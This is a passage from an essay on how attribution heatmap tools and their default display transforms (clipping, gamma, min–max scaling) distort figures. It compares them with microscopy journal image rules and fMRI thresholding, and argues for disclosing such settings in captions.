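The table compares these defaults using the four values from the earlier worked example. Suppose a map contains 10 pixels with an attribution of 1.00, 50 with 0.20, 500 with 0.04 and 5,000 with 0.01. The table shows how far up the colour scale each default places each value, counting only the positive half of signed scales centred on zero.

The table uses HistoX, a package built on PAIR's library, because PAIR's readme doesn't give a default percentile. HistoX has its own greyscale function, which clips at the 99th percentile and subtracts the minimum. The TorchCAM row is for a map already scaled to a maximum of 1, and the xai4mri row applies only the gamma.

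| Tool | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captum | 100% | 20% | 4% | 1% |
| SHAP | 100% | 20% | 4% | 1% |
| Zennit | 100% | 19% | 3% | 0% |
| grad-cam | 100% | 19% | 3% | 0% |
| HistoX | 100% | 100% | 16% | 0% |
| TorchCAM | 100% | 4% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| xai4mri | 100% | 72% | 53% | 40% |

An attribution of a fifth of the maximum can therefore appear at anything from 4% to 100% of the scale. TorchCAM squares the values, which turns a ratio of 5 between two attributions into 25, while xai4mri raises them to the power of 0.2, which reduces the same ratio to about 1.4. For the same attributions, the model appears to rely on a few small areas in TorchCAM's picture and on nearly everything in xai4mri's.

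Zennit and grad-cam place the values at the same positions, but their colours mean different things. All four values are positive, but Zennit would draw three of them in blue, as if they were evidence against the class, because min–max scaling moves the white midpoint away from zero.

### How a default becomes an undisclosed choice

In grad-cam's example code, the user picks a network, a layer and a class, then calls one function that lays the heatmap over the photograph. The readme gives advice on choosing the layer but doesn't mention the colour map or the scaling. An author who follows the example makes the first three choices consciously and may report them all, but the code uses default display settings that the author never has to choose.

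Software documentation doesn't always disclose display transforms. Fernandez's function takes a photograph, a mask, a colour map and an opacity. Both the May 2024 and July 2025 versions of its documentation describe these inputs, but neither mentions that the function squares the mask. A user would have to read the code to find this, where it appears as `** 2` in the line that applies the colours.

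The description in the grad-cam file on Hugging Face is also incomplete. It gives the result as a weighted sum of photograph and heatmap, but the code then divides that sum by its largest value. Suppose a dark scan has a brightness of 0.2 throughout, and the heatmap covers part of it with a colour at full strength. At equal weights, the overlay peaks at 0.6, and the division brightens the whole picture by two thirds. If a photograph has a white patch under the same colour, the peak is already 1 and the division changes nothing. The same heatmap therefore looks more vivid on the dark scan. Readers also need to know the divisor to use the formula given earlier for separating a heatmap from its photograph.

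xai4mri's documentation lists "gamma" and "clip_q" among its additional settings, but neither explains them nor gives their defaults. The values of 0.2 and 0.01 appear only in the source code. SHAP's documentation for its image plot, as of May 2026, doesn't explain how the function sets its colour limits. An author using either tool could describe every setting in the documentation and still leave out the step that most affects the picture.

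Even a reported setting can be ambiguous. An alpha of 0.7 makes the overlay 70% heatmap in Captum but 30% heatmap in TorchCAM, where alpha is the photograph's weight. TorchCAM's description calls alpha the transparency of the background image, although raising it makes that image more visible.

The form of the input can also change the scale. HistoX uses a per-image scale for a single image but a shared scale for a list, running from the smallest minimum to the largest 99th percentile among the images. An image can therefore look dimmer in a list than on its own, even when the method and all other arguments are the same.

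Matplotlib's default scaling can also change how the output of PAIR's library is displayed. PAIR's signed function returns values between −1 and 1 and keeps zero at zero. But if the values run from −0.3 to 1, Matplotlib's default moves zero from the middle of the colour scale to 23% of the way up. To keep zero in the middle, the author has to set Matplotlib's limits explicitly.

Developers copy drawing functions between projects, along with their default settings. Alibi Explain, an explanation library from Seldon, contains a function with the same name as Captum's. Alibi Explain's version also takes absolute values and has an outlier percentage of 2. AiTLAS, a toolbox for satellite and aerial images, contains grad-cam's functions for min–max scaling and jet colours. Naming the library in a caption may therefore not lead a reader to the project where the settings originated.

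Some options that authors may think of as cosmetic are part of the attribution method. grad-cam's readme describes two kinds of smoothing "to get nice looking CAMs". One combines the maps of flipped, brightened and darkened copies of the image, which tends to centre the map on the object. The other keeps only the main shared pattern (the first principal component) of the weighted activations, which removes a lot of noise. Both change the values before any display transform, so redrawing the finished map with other colours or limits can't undo them.

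### What a colour bar records

Captum divides attribution values by its clipping threshold before drawing them, so the colour bar runs from 0 to 1 whatever their original size. A map with a threshold of 0.9 and one with a threshold of 0.009 would have identical bars. Captum's plotting function returns the figure but not the threshold, so an author who wants to report the threshold has to calculate it separately. If the threshold is below 0.00001, Captum warns the author that the picture may be misleading, but the warning doesn't appear in the figure.

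SHAP's bar is more useful. The code passes the original values to the plotting function and sets the limits there, so the numbers on the bar are in the units of the attributions. It also calculates the limits before drawing the maps for the different classes, so readers can compare those maps. The bar still doesn't show that 0.1% of the values may lie beyond its ends.

The colour bar in xai4mri could mislead a careful reader. By default, it runs from −1 to 1, and the code that draws it receives the colours and the range but not the gamma. If a gamma of 0.2 is applied to values scaled to the maximum, an attribution of 1% of the maximum is shown at 0.40, which is orange. A reader who matches that orange to the bar would overestimate the attribution by a factor of 40. The colours make this worse, because red is already at full strength at 0.25 on the scale, which corresponds to about a thousandth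 of the maximum. The "true_scale" option replaces the −1 and 1 with limits taken from the data, but it is off by default and wouldn't correct the values in between.

### Settings that an author can pass on

Some software lets users set display choices in a form that an author could copy into a supplement. Google Cloud's *Configure visualization settings for AutoML image classification*, updated in September 2025, describes a block of named settings for the sign of the attributions shown, the lower and upper clipping percentiles, the colour map and the overlay. One sample block shows only positive attributions and clips them at the 70th and 99.9th percentiles. Anyone with the attributions and the block could recreate the picture with the same software.

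Named settings still need definitions. Google Cloud writes that the upper percentile "excludes" attributions above it from the highlighted areas, whereas clipping usually keeps them at full strength. If the description is literal, the sample setting would leave the 50 strongest pixels of a 224 by 224 image unhighlighted. A reader who sees only the word "clip" therefore can't tell whether the strongest pixels are shown brightest or left out.

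Julia-XAI's *VisionHeatmaps.jl*, a Julia package, lets the user pass the display steps to the drawing function as a "pipeline", which an author can save with the rest of the analysis. Keras' tutorial *Grad-CAM class activation visualization* includes the rescaling to 0–255 and the overlay directly in its example code, so a researcher who copies the code can at least see those steps.

Zennit can keep a partial record in the image file by storing a single-channel heatmap as levels from 0 to 255, with a table that assigns a colour to each level. Someone with the original file can change the colours or read each pixel's level directly. They would still need the map's minimum and maximum to convert levels to attributions, and converting the file to RGB would discard the levels.

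The colour table can also hide a transform. Zennit's developers found that stretching the colours by a factor of 2 made high values stand out better in print. In a symmetric map, every value beyond half the maximum then gets the full colour. The printed picture looks the same as if the values had been clipped, although the stored levels haven't changed.

### Papers and documentation schemes

Papers vary in how fully they disclose their display transforms. *LibraGrad* gives a full list of steps, while *Feature Accentuation* leaves its percentiles unstated. A handful of examples can't establish how common such omissions are, and neither can software defaults, because authors can change a default or describe it in the text. A survey would have to sample papers systematically and count the limits, the clipping and the colour map separately, since a paper may state one and omit the others. It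 would also need a rule for whether settings that appear only in released code count as disclosed.

Some documentation schemes for explanations describe a method instead of an individual figure. Boggust and colleagues proposed saliency cards in 2023 to help people choose between attribution methods. A card covers how a method calculates its values, how it responds to changes in the model and the data, and how people perceive the result. Sokol and Flach's 2020 explainability fact sheets cover a method's functional and operational properties, usability, safety and validation. Two papers that use the same method can share a card or fact sheet even if they clip their heatmaps at different percentiles.

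Checklists for medical-imaging AI apply to individual studies, so they could in principle cover the figures. Under the 2020 version of CLAIM, a widely used checklist, authors should describe their methods for explainability or interpretability, such as saliency maps, and how they validated them. The item doesn't mention colours, limits or clipping. An author could satisfy it by naming Grad-CAM and reporting how well its maps overlapped with radiologists' outlines, without stating what the brightest colour represents.

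## What do microscopy and brain imaging require?

Biologists were arguing about display settings before heatmaps of neural networks became common. A digital microscope image, like a heatmap, is a grid of numbers that most readers see only as a picture. Journals have had rules on adjusting microscope images for more than twenty years, and some of these rules mention gamma specifically. In brain imaging, much of the argument has been about thresholds.

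### How gamma came into journal rules

In *Drawing a line*, Frow (2012) studied the image guidelines of *Science*, the *Journal of Cell Biology* and the *Nature* journals, and gave three reasons for their timing. Photoshop had become standard in biology laboratories, misconduct involving images was attracting attention, and journals had switched from paper to electronic submission, which let editors inspect the pixels. Image manipulation was involved in 68% of the research misconduct cases that the US Office of Research Integrity opened in 2007–2008, up from 2.5% in 1989–1990, though part of that rise may reflect the better detection that electronic submission allowed.

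Frow found that the editors worried about fraud but were more concerned about "innocent", routine alteration. But the journals made the rules a matter of ethics by placing them among their editorial policies, separate from technical advice on file formats and resolution. *Nature Cell Biology* required the retraction of two papers because a researcher had assembled images using bands from different experiments, even though its investigation concluded that this did not change the interpretation of the findings.

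Other journals used the *Journal of Cell Biology*'s guidelines as a starting point. The 2004 version, which Frow quotes, forbids altering any specific feature of an image. Authors may adjust brightness, contrast or colour balance if they apply the change equally across the whole image and it does not obscure or eliminate information. Nonlinear adjustments, such as changes to gamma settings, "must be disclosed in the figure legend."

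These guidelines allow authors to use gamma adjustments, which are reversible, if they disclose them, but forbid clipping where it hides something, instead of asking authors to report it.

Clipping is easy to miss because it can be part of an ordinary contrast adjustment. Suppose a camera records values from 0 to 4,095, and an image contains background at 100, a faint fibre at 300 and a bright nucleus at 3,000.

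| Values displayed from black to white | Background | Fibre | Nucleus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4,095 | 6 | 19 | 187 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 0 | 57 | 255 |

The narrower range makes the fibre visible, but it turns the background black and gives everything above 1,000 the same white. The adjustment is a straight line between the two limits, so an author could call it linear and leave it out of the legend, even though a reader could not reverse it.

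*Effective image visualization for publications* (2021), a guide to preparing microscope images, is more tolerant. It describes removing the background entirely or clipping high intensities completely as misleading, but accepts some saturated pixels if they help the visualisation. A heatmap clipped at the 99th percentile could therefore be acceptable under this guide but not under a strict reading of the 2004 guidelines.

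Microscopists also disagreed about gamma. In a 2003 position statement, the Microscopy Society of America classed gamma correction as a generally acceptable operation that authors did not need to report.

### What current policies ask for

According to the Council of Science Editors' *3.4 Digital Images and Misconduct*, Rockefeller University Press (RUP), which publishes the *Journal of Cell Biology*, developed its guidelines in 2002, and many journals now use them. As of January 2026, RUP's *Editorial Policies* still require authors to disclose nonlinear adjustments, but now allow this in either the legend or the methods section. The *Journal of Biological Chemistry*'s *Collecting and presenting data* still requires disclosure in the legend. Springer's *Digital image integrity* and IOP Publishing's *Image manipulation* cover more kinds of adjustment.

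| Policy | What authors must state | Where |
|---|---|---|
| *Journal of Cell Biology*, 2004 | Nonlinear adjustments, such as gamma | Figure legend |
| RUP, January 2026 | Nonlinear adjustments, such as gamma | Figure legend or methods section |
| JBC | Nonlinear adjustments, such as gamma | Figure legend |
| *Digital image integrity*, microscopy section | Pseudo-colouring, threshold adjustments and gamma | Figure legend |
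| IOP Publishing | Changes to brightness, contrast, magnification and similar settings | The text, ideally the caption |

The location matters because many readers look at the figures first, and anyone who sees only a figure and its legend would miss a note in the methods section. Springer's policy also requires authors to define all colour scales in microscope images and give the intensity levels in the figure or legend. Of these policies, it comes closest to requiring a colour bar with real units. IOP Publishing's policy is the only one in the table that explicitly requires authors to declare ordinary changes in brightness and contrast.

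*CRISPR/Cas9-based QF2 knock-in at the tyrosine hydroxylase (th) locus* (2023), a paper on neurons in zebrafish, describes its image adjustments with unusual care. The fluorescent protein collects mainly in the cell bodies, so the thin projections extending from them are much dimmer, and fluorescence from deep in the brain is also weaker. The researchers first stretched each image linearly to fill the available range without cutting off any values. They then moved Photoshop's mid-tone slider, a nonlinear adjustment, to bring out the darker parts.

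They explain why they did this and in what order, and warn that the pictures show where the fluorescence is but do not represent its intensity linearly. Their account of the figure preparation gives no slider settings, though, so a reader can't use it to reverse the adjustment. They also adjusted the panels individually, so a reader can't safely compare brightness between them.

### Checklists for microscope images

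*Community-developed checklists for publishing images and image analyses* (Schmied, Nelson and colleagues, 2023) focuses on making figures understandable and reproducible, and leaves advice on avoiding image manipulation to earlier guidelines. A working group of QUAREP-LiMi, an international initiative on quality in light microscopy, developed the checklists. They have three levels: "minimal" items are non-negotiable, "recommended" items are the goal for most publications, and "ideal" items are for the future.

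Schmied and colleagues require the same adjustments and processing steps for all images being compared. They also consider a calibration bar (the microscopy term for a colour bar) essential when an image uses pseudo-colours or a nonlinear colour scheme. The bar should show absolute intensity values, so a bar from 0 to 1 on an image scaled by its own maximum would not meet this standard.

They also suggest showing a linearly adjusted greyscale version alongside any nonlinear or pseudo-coloured image. They include even viridis, which is perceptually uniform, because readers can interpret details most easily in grey. Version 2 of the *Checklist for image publishing* makes the comparison image a separate item, under which anyone who adjusts gamma should also provide a linear version. Readers can then see the effect of the adjustment without knowing what an exponent does. If the linear version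 is almost black, for example, they can see how much the gamma adjustment has brightened the weak values.

The advice on data is also relevant to display transforms. Researchers should work on a copy of the original image and measure it before adjusting intensities for display. The minimal level requires researchers to make the image files available, and Schmied and colleagues discourage the common promise to supply them "upon request" because it works poorly. They also mention an earlier proposal to process figures entirely by script and record every step, from microscope output to published picture, in a metadata file.

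A separate checklist covers software workflows. For a new workflow, authors should report at the minimal level key settings, such as those that differ from the defaults, and exact software versions where possible. An author who kept a heatmap library's default gamma might therefore not have to mention it, and a reader would have to use the version number to find it in the code. At the recommended level, the author would list every setting.

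### Do published figures comply?

In *Creating clear and informative image-based figures for scientific publications*, Jambor, Antonietti and colleagues (2021) audited 580 papers with photographs, microscope images or clinical images. The papers appeared in April 2018 in the top 15 journals in each of three fields. Two reviewers independently assessed each paper for scale bars, marked insets, accessible colours and explanations of what the images showed.

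| | Physiology | Cell biology | Plant sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale bars with dimensions for every image | 49% | 55% | 28% |
| No scale information for any image | 24% | 10% | 29% |
| Met every criterion for every image-based figure | 16% (28 papers) | 12% (19 papers) | 2% (6 papers) |

Overall, 53 of the 580 papers (9%) met every criterion, a strict standard since one poorly marked inset was enough to fail. The papers did better on individual items. Between 73% and 83%, depending on the field, fully explained their colours, although this meant naming the dye or substance each colour represented, not giving numerical values. In cell biology, 45% of papers had some images inaccessible to readers with the most common form of colour blindness.

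The audit shows that authors in leading journals often omit even a scale bar, and a missing scale bar is much easier to notice than an undisclosed gamma exponent. The audit did not check whether authors had disclosed gamma or contrast adjustments. *The reproducibility gap in graph neural network workflows for cell dynamics* (2026) applied the QUAREP-LiMi checklists to one published paper. Applying them to a large sample could in principle show how often authors fail to disclose these adjustments.

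There is also no evidence that the journal rules changed authors' behaviour. In 2002, the *Journal of Cell Biology* began screening the images in all accepted manuscripts. The Chronicle (2008) reported that the journal's editors had identified 250 papers with questionable figures and rejected 25 of them because the alterations affected the interpretation of the data. Ten years after the screening began, Frow reported the staff's estimate that 25% of submitted manuscripts contained inappropriately manipulated images and 1% had to be rejected for this reason.

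These figures show that screening catches problems before publication, but neither source compares the share of faulty images before and after the rules, so we can't tell whether it changed. The figures also combine all kinds of violation, from pasted bands to excessive contrast, so they can't show whether more authors began to disclose gamma. Even if a later count showed an improvement, it would be hard to separate the effect of the written rule from that of the screening, because authors at this journal know that editors may request the original data and revoke an acceptance.

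### Thresholded maps of the brain

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. Software divides the brain into small cubes, called voxels, and estimates how much the signal in each one changes during a task. It then divides the estimated effect by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty:

$$t = \frac{\hat\beta}{\mathrm{SE}(\hat\beta)}.$$

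The usual brain-imaging figure shows a grey image of the anatomy and colours only the voxels whose statistic exceeds a threshold. This resembles a thresholded heatmap, but the cut-off has a statistical reason. If a threshold lets through one voxel in 1,000 by chance, a brain with 100,000 voxels and no real effect would show about 100 coloured ones. Researchers therefore use stricter thresholds or require a cluster of neighbouring voxels to pass together.

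Regions that fail the test are left blank, so they look inactive but may not be. A threshold on the statistic can even hide the larger of two effects. An effect of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.05 has a statistic of 4, while an effect of 1.0 with a standard error of 0.4 has a statistic of 2.5. With a threshold of 3.1, only the smaller effect appears.

Taylor and colleagues (2023) proposed highlighting the strongest results without hiding the rest. Regions above the threshold appear in full colour with an outline, and those below it become more transparent as the statistic falls. The following invented example shows why this affects comparisons. Two analyses of the same scans produce slightly different statistics for four regions. The threshold is 3.1, and below it opacity is (statistic / threshold)².

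| Region | Statistic, analysis 1 | Statistic, analysis 2 | Visible with a hard threshold | Opacity with fading, 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.3 | 2.9 | Only in analysis 1 | 100% and 88% |
| B | 2.9 | 3.3 | Only in analysis 2 | 88% and 100% |
| C | 3.4 | 3.0 | Only in analysis 1 | 100% and 94% |
| D | 0.2 | 0.1 | In neither | 0.4% and 0.1% |

The two analyses have no coloured region in common with a hard threshold, but look almost the same with fading. The correlation between their statistics is 0.97.

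Taylor and colleagues made this point with real results from a project in which 70 teams analysed the same fMRI data. The teams' results seemed to conflict in thresholded maps, but agreed much more once the weaker results were visible. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore came from small differences near the cut-off.

That agreement does not show that the weak results are real, because all the teams used the same scans. They shared the same noise, so a chance pattern could appear faintly in every map. The shared input image caused a similar problem in the randomisation tests of heatmaps. Fading shows how much a result depends on the choice of analysis, but only new scans can show whether it holds for other data. Readers may also mistake faint colours for findings, so the outline around the regions that passed the test matters.

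Missing information about colour adds to the difficulty. Christen and colleagues (2013) examined more than 9,000 functional brain images published between 1996 and 2009 and found shortcomings in how the colour scales were explained. Jambor and colleagues' audit provides little evidence on this point, because the papers they examined contained few X-rays, brain scans or other clinical images.

### How far the comparison with heatmaps goes

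Readers of microscope images and heatmaps usually see only the picture, and the values behind it can be distributed similarly. The zebrafish neurons have bright cell bodies and dim projections, much as the fireboat heatmap has a few extreme pixels and a long tail. In both fields, it also matters to measure the values before adjusting them, since in heatmaps, capping attributions can change a method's score.

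However, a microscope image starts with recorded intensities, which editors can compare with the published picture. A linear display of those intensities is a natural baseline. A heatmap has no agreed equivalent. Two attribution methods can give different values for the same pixel, and even within one method, the raw version could be either the attribution for each colour channel or the combined value. The difference between microscopy and heatmaps is partly one of degree. Schmied and colleagues acknowledge that the definition of "raw data" depends on the microscopy technique, and that reconstructed images may have to replace recordings that are too large to keep. An fMRI map is closer to a heatmap, because its values also come from a series of calculations.

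Thresholds mean different things in brain maps and heatmaps. The statistic in a brain map includes an estimate of uncertainty, so researchers can work out how often noise would pass the cut-off. Most heatmaps have no error estimate for each pixel, so a mask of the top 10% doesn't show how many of those pixels would reappear if the analysis were repeated.

The journal rules were also designed largely to catch people who retouch images by hand. Frow's examples include pasting bands together and erasing specks of dust. Heatmap software normally applies the same operation to every pixel, so an author can follow the ban on altering specific features and still produce a misleading picture.

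Editors' detection methods would not help much either. CSE describes how changing a submitted figure's brightness and contrast can reveal inconsistencies in the background, which are clues to manipulation. Gamma changes the whole image, so it does not create these inconsistencies. But it can leave gaps in the histogram of an ordinary photograph. For example, a square root applied to an image with 256 levels moves level 1 to level 16, leaving levels 1 to 15 empty. Heatmap software usually avoids these gaps by applying the root to precise decimal values before converting them to 256 levels. To check a heatmap for gamma, an editor would need the attributions or the code.

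## Should disclosure be required, and what should it say?

Most readers of a heatmap have neither the attributions nor the code, so they depend on what the author states.

### The case for disclosure

Some display transforms remove information that readers cannot recover from the image. If a heatmap shows the absolute values of four nonzero attributions, 16 different sets of signed attributions would produce the same image. If the author clipped the values at 0.20, a region at full brightness could have an attribution of 0.20 or 20.

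Comparing heatmaps also requires information that the images do not show. An appendix to *Unpacking the Evaluators* (2026), a paper on evaluating explanations, presents heatmaps from several attribution methods to show whether each explanation is focused on a region, focused on a boundary or diffuse. It describes the maps as "normalized", with higher intensity for a stronger contribution. That could mean min–max normalisation or division by a percentile, with limits set separately for each map or shared across maps. The same attributions can look focused under one of these transforms and diffuse under another.

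A fuller description takes only a few sentences. *Expresso-AI*, for example, states that its heatmaps show absolute values scaled to the range 0 to 1, that 2% of the attributions fall outside this range as outliers, and that all frames of a video clip share one scale. Readers therefore know that they can compare brightness between frames of a clip but not between clips, and that the colours do not distinguish evidence for a diagnosis from evidence against it.

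A figure can also influence readers more than the text around it. *Go Figure* (Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2009 brain-imaging study that scanned a dead salmon. The study warned that testing thousands of voxels produces false positives unless researchers correct for the number of tests. Its only figure showed the coloured voxels before correction, and only the text reported that no clusters remained afterwards. According to Taylor and colleagues, people have often cited the study as proof that fMRI is unreliable, even though its title, abstract and text all give the intended message, and they blame the figure for this. This is their interpretation of how others cite the study, not an experimental result.

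*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a recent paper, explicitly calls for disclosure. It argues that every attribution method rests on assumptions, which authors should report with the heatmap. One item on its checklist asks whether the attributions are signed, absolute, normalised, clipped, smoothed, thresholded, aggregated or recoloured. The checklist is only a proposal, and even in the paper's own worked example for an image classifier, the entry for this item reads "pixel-level attribution" and mentions no display transform.

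### Class, score and sign

In 2019, Sundararajan and colleagues recommended that authors be transparent about their display choices and give users control over them. They also recommended labelling each heatmap with the name and score of the class it explains, since a heatmap usually explains the score for only one class. A map for "fireboat" means something different if the network gave that class a probability of 90% than if it gave it 2%. They further recommended stating whether the display distinguishes positive from negative attributions and, if it does, marking which is which.

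The label should also identify the kind of score being explained. The fireboat heatmap showed attributions for the class's probability, which depends on the raw scores of all the classes. Suppose a network chooses between two classes and gives the first a raw score of 5. The first class's probability is 73% if the other class has a raw score of 4, but 99% if the other has 0. Attributions for the probability therefore partly reflect evidence against the other class.

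Sundararajan and colleagues advise showing experts both positive and negative attributions at first, and leaving out the negative ones only if they prove mostly redundant. In the fireboat image, negative pixels always occurred with positive ones, probably because the two lay on either side of an edge. But a whole feature with negative attribution is worth showing because it counts against the class.

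Authors who have a reason for dropping the sign of their attributions can state it in a sentence. Siegel and colleagues took absolute values of their brain-scan attributions because their reference regions marked where the relevant signal was, but not whether it should raise or lower the prediction. From that explanation, readers can see that the maps don't show which regions raised the prediction and which lowered it.

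### Objections and replies

It may seem arbitrary to single out nonlinear displays, since no display is neutral. Authors can't always just show the raw values instead. *VisualScratchpad* (2026), a tool for analysing vision-language models, draws a grid of tokens against learned features and normalises each column because, the paper explains, raw values are difficult to analyse. Users can also normalise by row or not at all. The invented grid below shows each value divided by the largest in its column or row.

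| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Token A, raw | 10 | 0.2 |
| Token B, raw | 5 | 0.4 |
| Token A, by column | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Token B, by column | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Token A, by row | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| Token B, by row | 1.0 | 0.08 |

Feature 2 seems to belong mainly to token B when the values are scaled by column. When they are scaled by row, feature 1 dominates both tokens and feature 2 hardly matters. Neither version uses a curve or a cut-off.

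Nonlinearity is a poor test for which transforms a paper should disclose. A linear transform can still hide magnitudes, as when each image is divided by its own maximum, and some nonlinear transforms, such as gamma, are reversible. A better rule would require disclosure of any transform that readers need to know about to assess the figure's claim and can't infer from the figure. This would include column-wise normalisation as well as clipping.

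Such a rule would still let authors choose their display, including one that others dislike, as long as they disclose it. *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* (2025) keeps a rainbow colour map, which it acknowledges is controversial but describes as the current norm for saliency maps. It also explains what the colours mean, from dark blue for areas of no interest to red for the most important ones.

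Captions may go unread. The salmon study stated its corrected result in words, and users of InterpretML overlooked a colour scale right next to the plot. Burns, Lee and colleagues (2023) note in *From Invisible to Visible* that adding information such as instructions for reading a chart is commonly recommended, but that its effects were largely unknown. Disclosure is therefore easier to defend as a way for a reviewer, a doubtful doctor or someone repeating the study to check what the figure supports than as protection for hurried readers. The most important words can also go inside the figure, such as "absolute values" on the colour bar.

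Released code contains every setting and can resolve ambiguities in a caption, but it is not enough on its own. Using it may require the model, the data and the right software versions, and readers have to suspect a problem before they look. Taylor and colleagues likewise welcome shared brain-imaging data as a complement to informative figures, but not as a replacement. Files can also be lost, as the original data had been when they wanted to redraw the salmon results. They used a scan of another dead fish instead.

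Detail can burden clinicians and lay users. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that people may start ignoring a cluttered explanation. *Making the Invisible Visible* (2021), which weighs the benefits and risks of adding background information to charts, warns that too much transparency can reduce trust. It adds that disclosure could expose creators with minoritised identities to undeserved criticism, though a clipping percentile reveals little about who made a figure.

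An interface can hide the details until the reader asks for them. In Panigrahi and colleagues' bird study, 18 of 24 participants liked overlays that named a part of the bird only when they pointed at it, even though the overlays added information. This is only indirect support, because the overlays explained the picture's content, not its settings. In a paper, one sentence can cover many figures. Tětková and colleagues state once that all their heatmaps run from red for −1 through white for zero to green for 1.

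A careful caption could also make an unfaithful attribution seem more credible. Disclosing the exact percentile used for display is no evidence that the method reflects what the network does, so it can't replace sanity checks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* has a separate checklist item for the results of those checks, and advises against basing strong claims about the model's reasoning solely on a method that is largely insensitive to the model's parameters.

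*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) reports an inverse relationship between comprehension and trust in visual explanations of biased models, so better understanding does not always raise trust. Lower trust is the right outcome if a model is unfair.

The wording of a caption can also influence readers. Georgia Tech's *Study Shows Election Data Visualization Design Can Be a Powerful Persuasion Tool* describes research in which annotations led people to different conclusions from the same visualisation. The caption "Values below the 80th percentile removed as noise" implies that the values were noise, while "Values below the 80th percentile not shown" describes only the operation.

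### Alternatives to disclosure

Some display faults need to be fixed, because disclosing them in a caption would not make the text legible. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) studied SHAP and LIME plots for languages written from right to left. In these plots, the attributions can be correct while the labels are misaligned and the letters separated.

A fixed standard display, such as clipping every heatmap at the 99th percentile, would prevent authors from choosing the most flattering setting. A similar proposal for brain maps holds that even an arbitrary threshold is fair if everyone uses it. Taylor and colleagues reply that studies differ in sample size, noise and equipment, so the same threshold affects them differently. When they removed participants one at a time from a single dataset, one cluster disappeared and later reappeared. Heatmaps also differ in how concentrated they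 are, so a shared 99th-percentile cap would not make comparisons between them fair.

A different formula can make some disclosure unnecessary. *CHiQPM* (2025), a paper on interpretable image classifiers, replaces the usual per-image scale with one that depends on how active a feature is. For a feature's map $M$, it gives each point the colour for

$$\frac{M}{\max(M)}\cdot\min\!\left(\frac{f}{\mu},\,1\right),$$

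where $f$ is the feature's activation on the image and $\mu$ is a reference level for that feature. If the activation is a quarter of the reference level, the map peaks a quarter of the way up the colour scale, and readers can see that it is weak. But every activation above the reference level gets the same peak colour, so the author has a new cap to disclose.

Paired panels show the plain and transformed versions side by side. Taylor and colleagues fixed the salmon figure this way, adding the corrected result next to the uncorrected one. Readers can see what a transform does without understanding its formula, but they still need a colour bar to read magnitudes.

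Sliders let each reader choose how much to show. In Panigrahi and colleagues' bird study, eight participants used the filtering controls to reduce the amount of information, and seven used them to add it gradually. However, a screenshot of the picture doesn't record the slider's setting.

*Enhancing XAI Interpretation through a Reverse Mapping from Insights to Visualizations* (2025) explores displays that adapt to reduce misunderstandings. With such displays, two colleagues could discuss the same attributions while looking at different pictures, so recording the settings matters more.

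Releasing the raw attributions fully solves the problem of lost information. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, one value per pixel takes about 0.2 megabytes at 32-bit precision, so a thousand maps need about 200 megabytes. However, this helps only people who redraw the figure.

| Approach | Problem it solves | Problem it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Readers can't tell which conclusions a figure supports | Lost values stay lost, and some readers skip the caption |
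| Fixed standard display | Authors can choose a flattering setting | The same setting affects different data differently |
| Paired panels | Readers can't picture what a transform did | Magnitudes still need a colour bar |
| Sliders | Readers need different amounts of detail | Readers may stop at the picture they expected |
| Raw attributions | Signs, magnitudes and clipped values are missing | Readers who don't redraw the figure gain nothing |

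### What the author must state

Of the three properties from the first section (keeping ratios, keeping order and being reversible), reversibility most affects how much an author has to write. If a transform is reversible, the author only needs to give the formula with its constants, or a colour bar in the original units.

If a transform is irreversible, an author can only describe what was lost. For clipping, this description includes the threshold, the share of pixels beyond it and the share of the attribution those pixels hold. For a dropped sign, it states that the sign was dropped and, ideally, gives the negative share of the absolute total. In the earlier wolf example, with attributions of +3, +1, −3 and 0, the collar's negative attribution makes up 3/7 (43%) of that total.

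A colour bar in original units shows some of the display transform without words. For example, if a map's attributions have magnitudes from 0 to 0.90, the author can label the bar with the value each colour stands for.

| Display | Label a quarter of the way up | Label halfway up | Label at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, all values positive | 0.225 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Square root | 0.056 | 0.225 | 0.90 |
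| Logarithm, from 0.0009 | 0.005 | 0.028 | 0.90 |
| Linear, clipped at 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Absolute values of signed data | 0.225 | 0.45 | 0.90 |

Readers can recognise a square root or logarithm from the unevenly spaced labels on the colour bar. A clipped bar shows the limit, but not that some pixels exceed it, unless the author labels the top "0.20 or more". The bar for absolute values is identical to the one for a map with only positive values, so the author has to state in words that the signs were removed.

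A disclosure that gives the scaling formula without its limits is also incomplete. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which explains classifiers of electrical disturbances, gives its min–max formula and names its colour map, cividis. It displays a mean explanation and maps of how much the explanations vary. Each map is scaled to run from 0 to 1, so readers would need each map's original minimum and maximum to compare their magnitudes.

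The order of the steps also matters. *Token-Based Affordance Grounding with Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), a paper on locating the parts of objects that people can use, describes its processing in an appendix. The method divides each map by its maximum value, raises the results to the power of 0.75, blurs them and then applies min–max normalisation. The power alone would turn 0.20 into 0.30, which a reader could reverse. After the blur, each value also depends on its neighbours, so a caption that gave only the exponent would make the processing seem easier to reverse than it is.

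### Research papers, products and medical use

The case for requiring disclosure is strongest in research papers, because the figure is evidence for a claim, other researchers may build on it, and disclosure usually takes only a few sentences. Steps that readers can't reverse belong in the caption, as does the use of separate scales in a figure meant for comparison. The exact sequence of steps and the software version can go in the methods section or the code.

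Product interfaces have less room for text, but they can store display settings as data. *GeoXplain* stores weather fields separately from attributions, each with its own units and colour map, and lets users switch between heatmaps and contour lines. An interface like this could show the current settings on request and automatically add them to any exported image. The default view still needs a short label, because many users will never open the details.

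In medical use, a doctor needs to know how to read the picture. For an unsigned heatmap scaled separately for each scan, two sentences could be enough: "Colours compare areas within this scan only. A bright area may count for or against the finding." The people who test the system need the full list of exact settings, because if the clipping changed after a trial, doctors would no longer see what the trial tested.

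Taylor and colleagues note that clinicians who use brain maps often include completely unthresholded images, to see more context and avoid missing something.

### Two example captions

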